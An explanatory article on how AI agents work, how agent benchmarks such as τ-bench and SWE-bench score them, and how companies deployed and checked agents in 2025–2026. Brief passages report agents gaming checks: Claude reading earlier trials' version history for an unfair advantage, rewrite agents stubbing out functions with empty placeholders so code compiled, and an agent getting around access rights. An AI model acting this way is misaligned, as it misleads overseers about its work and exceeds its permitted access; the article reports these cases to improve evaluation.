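# AI Agents in Production and the Reliability of Agent Benchmarks, 2025–2026

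## What an AI agent is and how a benchmark scores one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, uses tools over several steps to finish a task, choosing each step based on earlier results. The tools are software functions such as web searches, database queries and terminal commands. Agents came into everyday use during 2025 and 2026. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists the common types as agents that write code, research questions, operate a computer through its screen, or hold conversations, for instance in customer support.

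Developers and buyers compare agents largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. In SWE-bench, one of the best known, agents try to fix reported problems in real software projects. The result is usually reported as a single percentage. What we can infer from a score of 80% about an agent's performance on new work depends on what happens during a run and what the grader checks afterward.

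### Once round the loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which also use a language model but follow a sequence of steps that a programmer fixed in advance. A workflow for a web shop might always classify the customer's message, fetch the order and draft a reply. An agent receives the message and a set of tools, and the model decides each step.

The model only takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that it has no memory between calls and cannot execute anything. Other software therefore has to call the model and act on its output. That software sends the model the customer's message, the shop's rules and a description of each tool, which together are called the observation. The model returns an action, which is either a message to the customer or a request,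 in a set format, to call a tool, such as a function that looks up an order by its number. The software runs the function, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing reply or the software reaches a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and controls when the agent stops. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as the shop's database in this example, a code repository, a website or a whole computer. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and calls the part that runs the loop the "harness", while Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. An evaluation harness is separate software that sets up benchmark tasks, runs agents on them and scores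 the results.

An agent's benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and the environment together. Suppose a model writes a tool request with a stray comma in it. One scaffold rejects the request as malformed and the run fails, while another repairs the same request and the run succeeds. The environment can also change a score, since a question about the live web may lose its correct answer when a page changes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem because a difference between two models' scores may come from the models or from their scaffolds and environments. They propose holding everything except the model constant. That would show which model contributes more under one scaffold, but not which finished product works best, because products come with their own scaffolds.

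### From reset to score

An invented task can show how the parts of a benchmark work. It is modelled on the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which test customer-service agents. A customer called Dana has ordered a kettle by mistake and wants to cancel order 1042 and find out how much the refund will be.

| Part | In the kettle task |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Dana's request, plus the shop's rules: cancel only pending orders, and only after the customer confirms the order and the reason |
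| Starting state | A database in which order 1042 is pending and cost $38.50 |
| Permitted tools | Find a customer, look up an order, cancel a pending order |
| Budget of steps | 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages |
| Grader | A program that compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for "38.50" |
| Averaging rule | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, then the mean over all tasks |

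The evaluation harness first resets the database so nothing remains from earlier runs. A second language model plays Dana, working from a private description of what she wants, and opens the conversation. The agent asks for her email address, finds her account and looks up the order, which is still pending. It tells her what it is about to do and asks her to confirm. She does, the agent calls the cancellation tool, and the order's status changes to "cancelled". The agent tells Dana she will get $38.50 back, and the conversation ends.

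The grader then checks whether the final database matches the one that a correct cancellation would produce, and whether the agent's messages contain the required amount. It ignores most of the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Yao and colleagues give each check a value of 0 or 1 and multiply them, so a run must pass both to earn the point. An agent that earned the point on 80 out of 100 tasks would score 80%.

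Checking the database matters because an agent can report success without achieving it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Wrong grades and faulty tasks

If the agent cancels order 1042 without asking Dana to confirm, it breaks one of the shop's rules, but the run still passes because the final database is correct. This is a false positive, meaning the grader accepts a run that should have failed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, in their benchmark, a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation.

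A false negative is a successful run that the grader rejects. Suppose the agent does everything correctly and tells Dana to expect "thirty-eight dollars and fifty cents". The program searches for "38.50", finds nothing and records a fail. Anthropic found a similarly literal grader on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. The grader marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic also found other faults, including ambiguous instructions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from the grader alone.

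Both errors violate outcome validity, a condition described in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Outcome validity requires the grader to report success if and only if the agent did the task. The paper also describes task validity, which requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test.

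The task would lack validity if the kettle had already shipped. The shop's rules would then forbid cancellation, and the task would test whether the agent checks the status and refuses. The correct final database would be the same as the starting one, so an agent that did nothing would pass without reading the rules or looking up the order. τ-bench had this flaw. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 38% of its airline tasks were deliberately impossible requests of this type, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had scored about 35%.

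A task is also invalid if a capable agent cannot pass it. If the cancellation tool is offline during the test, no agent can cancel the order, so a score of zero is not evidence of low ability. The same fault can be a problem with both the task and the grader. A grader that also required an explanation to the customer would have caught the do-nothing agent, and the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues also lists that flaw among its grader checks.

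### Why an exam is easier to mark

An agent can usually reach the same result by many good routes, whereas a multiple-choice question has one correct letter. The agent might find Dana by email or by name and postcode, and it might check the order before or after asking for her reason. A grader that requires a particular sequence of tool calls will mark good runs as failures, so Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. But a grader that checks only the end state cannot detect a fault in the path, such as the missing confirmation in the kettle task. Benchmark designers have to choose which of these errors to accept. There may also be more than one good end state. Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the official answer.

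An agent can also change the task for the next agent, unlike a person answering an exam question. If the reset fails after one run, the next agent finds order 1042 already cancelled, and its score depends partly on what the previous agent did.

Chance also affects an agent's score. The model and the simulated customer both choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Running each task once can't show this variation, so some researchers also report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task.

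An agent also acts on its surroundings, so one with access to a computer's files may find material it was not meant to have. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. An evaluation harness therefore has to keep the agent from finding the answers in its surroundings, as well as check the answers it gives.

### What 80% might mean

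Even with perfect tasks and a perfect grader, a score of 80% measures performance only on the tasks in the benchmark. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions were chosen. For example, τ-bench's retail set has 115 tasks. If an agent passed 80% of them in one run each, and the tasks were a random draw from all tasks of that type, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on all such tasks would be roughly 73% to 87%. NIST studied question-and-answer tests for language models and found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The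 same reasoning applies to agents. However, generalized accuracy covers only similar tasks, and people use benchmark scores to draw much broader conclusions.

The most modest use of a benchmark score is to rank agents. A ranking can survive a good deal of error. For example, a lax grader that added ten points to every agent's score would not change the order. The order still has to hold on new tasks, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest among 149 teams building agents for industrial maintenance, with a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. For planning, the rank correlation between the leaderboard and the final evaluation was 0.69 across the 20 entries compared, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. For execution it was −0.13, but with only 13 entries, that figure is compatible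 with no correlation or a moderate one in either direction. The planning result is more reliable, and it suggests that a leaderboard partly predicts which agents will do well on new tasks.

A score can also be treated as a measure of an ability, such as "software engineering" or "following a company's rules". *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this with the statistics used to compare candidates who took different exams. It gives each agent an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*. In the simplest such model, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). An agent whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 1.4 units succeeds about 80% of the time. If the task is one unit harder, the same agent succeeds about 60% of the time. A score of 80% therefore reflects the difficulty of the tasks as much as the ability of the agent. The paper reports useful predictions for coding tasks and for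 pairings of model and scaffold that were held out from the fitting.

A score that predicts how an agent will do on other coding tasks still doesn't show what ability the benchmark measures. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, borrows the term content validity from psychology for whether a test covers everything its name implies or only the part that is easy to score. Cancelling a kettle order, for example, is a small part of customer service. The complaint predates agents, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work arguing that many AI benchmarks do not measure what they are said to measure.

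The most ambitious use of a score is to predict an agent's usefulness, for example that it will handle about 80% of a shop's requests properly. Caban calls a score's ability to do this predictive validity, and the only way to establish it is to compare scores with results in real use. The shop's requests may be easier or harder than the benchmark's, and its customers are real people rather than simulations. Caban cites an experiment that ran τ-bench's retail tasks with both simulated customers and human participants in four countries. Swapping one simulator for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation understated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Usefulness also depends on things a pass rate doesn't measure, such as speed. Patel and colleagues describe two agent designs that scored similarly on single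 requests but whose response times on follow-up requests differed by a factor of 4.2.

Benchmark scores can also underestimate how well an agent will do at work. Benchmarks usually cap the number of steps or the amount of text a model may produce, while a business with a valuable task can afford to let the agent run longer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

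## How deployed agents are built and checked

Language-model agents began as research prototypes in 2022 and 2023. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as Wikipedia searches. Yao later helped create τ-bench. In spring 2023, the open-source program Auto-GPT let anyone with access to OpenAI's models give a similar loop a broad goal and leave it to run, but it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. That June, OpenAI released models trained to request tools in a set format, which made it easier to connect a model to existing software.

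Companies then turned the loop into products. Salesforce began selling Agentforce, a system for building customer-service agents, in October 2024. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, grew out of an engineer's side project, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2025. A small Microsoft team started Copilot Cowork, an agent for multi-step office tasks, in January 2026 and released it worldwide about four and a half months later. Agents wrote most of the product's code, according to the company's *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses OpenAI's usage records to show that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development.

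### The parts of a deployed agent

A deployed agent runs the same loop as an agent in a benchmark, but its mistakes affect real customers and data. The company running it therefore has to limit what the agent can do and record what it does.

The model usually comes from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the company deploying the agent steers it with a written prompt. One system may use several models. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes an overnight run in which a manager agent approved plans, a second agent wrote each feature of a phone app, and two reviewers, one running Claude and the other GPT, checked the result.

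The kettle task needed only three tools. A real shop might add others for refunds, deliveries and stock. Each added tool lets the agent do more but also increases the damage it can cause.

The context is the text that the scaffold sends the model at each call. A long job produces more text than fits, so teams keep notes in files. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and saved them in a document for later agents to follow. Sumner also deliberately withheld context from the reviewing agents, which saw the proposed change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

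Permissions determine which actions the software will carry out, even when a model fails to follow its instructions. Two minutes into the full translation, Sumner's agents began running commands that disturbed one another's unsaved work. A new instruction forbidding those commands was enough to stop this. Later, some of Bun's tests threatened to use up the computer's resources, so Sumner had the operating system cap memory and processor use, though the machine still crashed several times.

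A person can approve an agent's plan, its individual actions or its finished work. Claude Code asks by default before each action, and users can turn this off. A shop might let its agent look up orders freely but require an employee to approve large refunds.

Finally, the system logs the trajectory so people can later find out what happened. Blahunka had another agent use the saved transcripts to sort every second of the 14.6-hour run into categories. The model had been working for only 26% of the time, and tests, builds and waiting took up much of the rest. After some changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

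### Fixed workflows and open loops

How much a company must control an agent through permissions and approvals depends on whether the model or its developers choose the steps. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an insurance team that chose them in advance. Its system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works freely within each stage but cannot skip or reorder the stages.

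When the stages run in a fixed order, the team can test each one separately, trace an error to the stage that caused it and predict the cost of a case. A fixed order is less flexible, though, because the system cannot handle a case that the programmers did not foresee. An open-ended loop can handle such a case by looking up something unexpected or trying a second approach. But nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take or what it will cost, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

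Many systems combine a fixed sequence of steps with agents that decide how to carry out each step. In the Bun project, a script had one agent translate each file, two review the translation and another apply the corrections. Each agent decided how to do its part. That freedom caused a problem when Sumner asked for all the components to compile, or convert into a runnable program. Agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

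### What teams reported in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* is the main source of evidence about which of these designs companies choose. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid survey responses. Only 86 of the responses concerned deployed agents, while the others described prototypes, research systems or retired systems, or did not give a stage. All 20 interviewed teams had real users, with 14 teams in full production and six in final pilots.

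The study's best-known percentages come from different groups, and many survey respondents skipped questions.

| Finding | Group | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | Survey, deployed agents | 60 |
| 70% of teams prompt an existing model and do not train it further | Interviews | 20 |
| 80% use a structured workflow | Interviews | 20 |
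| 74% have people check the agent's output | Survey, deployed agents | 31 |
| 75% evaluate without a benchmark set | Interviews | 20 |
| 38% rank core technical performance as the biggest obstacle | Survey, deployed agents | 29 |

Deployed agents often have tight step limits, and 47% take fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. Of 31 respondents, 23 (74%) used human checks to evaluate their agents. About half also used a language model as a grader, and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most.

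The 80% figure means that much of the study is about systems closer to workflows than to agents, under Anthropic's distinction between the two. This applies to most of the 16 structured systems, although a model still makes choices within their stages. Only one interviewed team allowed unconstrained exploration. Its agent moved software to a new version of the data-processing system Spark. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy where errors cannot reach the live system, and automated tests checked its changes before they left.

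"Core technical performance" in the last row covers reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users. Compliance came first for 17% of respondents and governance for 3%. The interviews suggest that teams cope with unreliable agents by limiting the harm an error can do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. For example, one agent diagnoses faults in a live system and proposes a plan, but an engineer carries it out. Three teams used sandboxes. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Many companies also gave agents first to their own staff, who can spot and correct mistakes. Employees were the main users of 52% of the deployed agents in the survey.

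The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional networks and at technical events about agents, so teams that follow agent research are probably overrepresented. The samples are also small. Even if the 60 teams that answered the question about steps were a random sample of all deployed agents, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from roughly 56% to 79%. For human checking it would be about 57% to 86%. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had built their own scaffolds, while 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents used ready-made frameworks, so a finding from one group may not hold for the other.

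All the figures are self-reported, and the study has no group of failed deployments for comparison. The researchers did not measure which agents were better, so the data cannot support their lay summary's conclusion that "the best agents are deliberately simple". The fuller survey data, which include prototypes, allow a partial comparison. Systems in that full sample tended to run for more steps than the deployed systems alone. Teams may have tightened the limits before release, as several interviewees said, or simpler projects may have been more likely to reach users.

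The study is good evidence that restricted, closely supervised agents were common in 2025, but weak evidence that restricting an agent makes it succeed. Its data are also more than a year old.

### Longer runs in 2026

Usage records avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

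Experienced users also supervised differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more turns, 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the comparison does not prove that experience caused the shift, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

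Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications from the recorded text, so they leave out any human review that took place elsewhere.

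OpenAI's records show more ambitious use. Johnston and colleagues found that over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. That figure counts requests, whether or not the agents succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of success in its own research work. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

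The most ambitious uses are large software rewrites. Sumner supervised up to 64 agents at once to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust. The Rust version passed the full test suite after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its models before release, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, provides some outside confirmation that the Rust version is in use, having found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files inside the released Claude Code program.

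GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was slower and more gradual. Engineer's Codex reports that it produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, did most of the work with a team's help. He said it took three weeks of working time and cost about $120,000 in model use. The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases in the process. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that the project combined automated tests with human review.

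These cases mostly concern a different group from the 2025 survey, so they do not overturn its findings. The survey counted each system once and covered 26 fields, including insurance and human resources. Usage records count turns or tool calls, so heavy users count for more, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. The two kinds of evidence largely agree where they overlap. A 45-second turn leaves little time for a long series of actions, and a person was still involved in most tool calls.

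The rewrites resemble the survey's one exception, the agent that moved software to a new version of Spark. In both, agents could work freely because software could check the result. Engineer's Codex similarly argues that in rewrites generally, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, which an insurance claim lacks. Agents are therefore likely to gain freedom first in work that is easy to check. The survey's limit of 10 steps is probably already out of date for coding, but only a new survey could show whether it still holds for customer service or insurance.

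Human supervision has also changed in these projects. On October 21, 2026, the nine engineers working on Copilot Cowork merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each, which is too many for anyone to read carefully in a day. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on the riskier changes and those where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

### How teams check their agents

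Before release, many teams start by trying the product and reading its answers. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in early 2025 who build products with language models, including agents. The interviewees' practices ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised testing. The paper also cites research at Microsoft, where manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' evaluation effort. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a reasonable response to unpredictable software and that teams should make them more systematic instead of abandoning them.

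Several teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* built private test sets to check their agents. They began with questions and answers that experts had approved, then added cases from real use. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams had such a benchmark. Four of those adapted existing material such as support tickets and test cases, and one had experts write the answers from scratch. The other 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Only 39% of survey respondents with deployed agents had compared them with existing software, human work or another alternative.

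Human checking is slow, so some teams have a second model grade the output. In the interviews, every team that did this also used human reviewers. The grading model gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, they would miss wrong answers that received high scores.

Coding teams have an advantage here because they can run the program. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks on some operating systems, and Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now did not. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran the instruction inside it, but Rust removed the instruction from the version built for users, so that version failed even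 though the test version worked. In benchmark terms, the tests had produced a false positive, and few benchmark tasks have nearly as many tests as Bun.

Teams therefore keep checking after release. Bun's developers first offered the Rust version as a preview. They also run a program that continuously feeds unusual inputs to parts of the software and sends any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for people to review. Companies can also watch for changes in speed, errors, complaints and how often users interrupt. Anthropic concludes from its own study that effective oversight will require new infrastructure for monitoring agents in use, partly because model developers see only part of what happens. They often cannot tell which tool calls belong to the same task, but the company running the agent usually can.

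Public benchmarks play a small part in building and checking deployed agents. Some industries have no suitable public data, and interviewed teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling their own. Other teams customise the agent so heavily for each client, with private tools or local dialects, that no shared test would fit. In some jobs, the right answer becomes clear too late for a quick automatic test. An insurer, for example, may learn of an agent's mistake only when it loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

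Public benchmarks also often test models apart from the products built on them. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams could see from their own tests that a product had failed, but could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model or the document retrieval software. A public score does not identify the cause either, and it is based on someone else's tasks. It can help a company decide which models to try, but the company still needs its own tests and logs to decide whether an agent is ready and what to fix.

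## What SWE-bench and other coding benchmarks measure

SWE-bench and its two main revisions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, all work the same way. Each task undoes a change that programmers made to a real program and tests whether an agent can make an equivalent change. This gives the benchmarks realistic code and an automatic grader, but it limits which parts of a programmer's work they can measure.

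### From a bug report to a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. Careful contributors also add tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

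Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from pull requests to 12 popular software projects written in Python. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a pull request only if the code installed and ran properly and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

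In SWE-bench, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the human-written fix, called the gold patch. After the agent edits the code, the evaluation harness runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the problem is gone, and the regression tests, which passed before the fix, check that existing features still work. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. The median task has 51 regression tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

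Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, while the average gold patch changes 33 lines in one or two files.

### A task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that SymPy's `kernS` function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report includes a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, along with the error message, which shows that the function uses a variable named `kern` before giving it a value.

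An agent might search the project for `kernS`, run the example to reproduce the crash, and read the function to find why this input leaves `kern` without a value. It would then edit the function and run the example again. After the agent submits its change, the harness runs a hidden test that calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). It also runs regression tests to check that the change didn't break anything that used to work.

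The task is fair because any correct repair will pass. But an agent could also pass by adding a special case for this one piece of text and leaving the bug in place for similar inputs. The developers who reviewed the task for OpenAI gave its tests the best possible rating, but that rating covered only whether the tests would reject a correct fix. They could report that a test was too easy to cheat only in a free-text comment.

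In other tasks, the tests do catch a partial repair. Jimenez and colleagues describe a bug in Sphinx, a software documentation generator, that misformatted one section when a certain setting was on. A model found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. The attempt failed because one of the tests ran with the setting off.

### The first scores

Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best score in the original SWE-bench paper, from October 2023, solving 1.96% of the tasks. This is a poor baseline for today's agents because Claude 2 was not run as an agent. A search program chose files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model had to write its change in a single response without running any code. At one of the tested limits on how much text the model received, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When given the right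 files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

Better scaffolds account for much of the early progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 simpler tasks, with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. By August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the full SWE-bench.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

Flawed tasks caused some of the remaining failures. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores a setting called `copy` and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning with the exact wording the maintainers chose while discussing the fix. An agent that saw only the issue had almost no chance of guessing that wording.

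OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove tasks whose issues were too vague or whose tests would reject valid solutions. It recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on both problems, and OpenAI excluded the task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3. Reviewers objected to the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. After also removing tasks with other serious faults, OpenAI had discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the longer ones as possible.

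GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set was fairer, but it was also easier. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% in Verified. However, OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, so the larger share of quick tasks does not fully explain the increase. This supports OpenAI's view that many of the original tasks were unfair. Some of the removed tasks may still have tested relevant programming skills, since engineers also have to deal with vague bug reports.

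### What the 500 tasks contain

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) combined the reviewers' time estimates with the size of the gold patches.

| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
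| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | Not given |

The time estimates are rough. The research group METR had engineers fix four issues from the "under 15 minutes" category, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the number of lines changed, like the estimates, suggests that most tasks are small.

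Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as new features and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They attribute the large share of small bugs partly to how the benchmark was built. A pull request that fixes one isolated fault and comes with its own tests is more likely to pass the filters than a large redesign. The human reviewers then removed issues that an engineer could have clarified by asking a question.

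The tasks also come from a narrow range of software. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of the full benchmark's tasks, or 37%, come from Django, a web framework. In Verified, Django's share is nearly half, and the five largest projects supply more than 80% of the tasks. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. An agent could therefore score well by being good at Django, and models have probably been trained on much of this public code.

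In some tasks, the issue already suggests a fix, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the tasks too easy. Aleithan and colleagues call this "solution leak". Brand and Denain reply that users often propose fixes in real bug reports, and that many projects ask them to. Such tasks are realistic, but they test whether an agent can evaluate and apply a suggestion more than whether it can find the cause of a bug.

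Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. That skill is useful but much narrower than software engineering. They wrote before OpenAI found in 2026 that leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory, which makes scores on these 500 tasks weaker evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar code.

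### What SWE-bench Pro changed

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to provide longer tasks on code that models were less likely to have been trained on. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, mainly in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers excluded tasks that needed only very small changes and limited the number from any one project. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in about four files, roughly three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench.

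The benchmark has three parts. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks, while Scale keeps another 858 private so it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The other 276 come from private code that Scale bought from start-ups. The public projects use copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this discourages companies from training on the code. But the licences can't prevent it, because the code is still on the open web. The start-ups' code is better protected because it is private, and models scored lower on it. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the start-up tasks. The gap could come from unfamiliar code, harder tasks or both.

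Scale also had people rewrite the issue descriptions given to the agent and add a list of requirements, whereas OpenAI had discarded unclear issues. Where needed, they also specified the names of new functions that the hidden tests would call. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, a website that catalogues books. The requirements include the name of the function that must fetch the data and the file it belongs in. They also specify that if Google Books returns several matches for one ISBN, the program must log a warning and skip the book.

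With these additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks, compared with 8.4% when it had only the problem description. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to hidden tests that reject valid solutions, for instance because a function has a different name. This probably explains much of the drop, but the experiment cannot separate those cases from ones where the agent misunderstood what the user wanted. Either way, SWE-bench Pro mostly tests whether agents can carry out a detailed specification.

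### How the scores rose

Scores rose quickly on all three versions, as the table shows. The latest scores come from Anthropic, as reported in DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The December 2025 score on SWE-bench Pro comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). The two best-model scores on Verified come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

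| Benchmark | Date | Model | Tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 16% | OpenAI |
| Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Verified | About August 2025 | Best model | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| Verified | February 2026 | Best model | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| Verified | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | DataNorth |
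| Pro, public tasks | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| Pro | December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% | SiliconANGLE |
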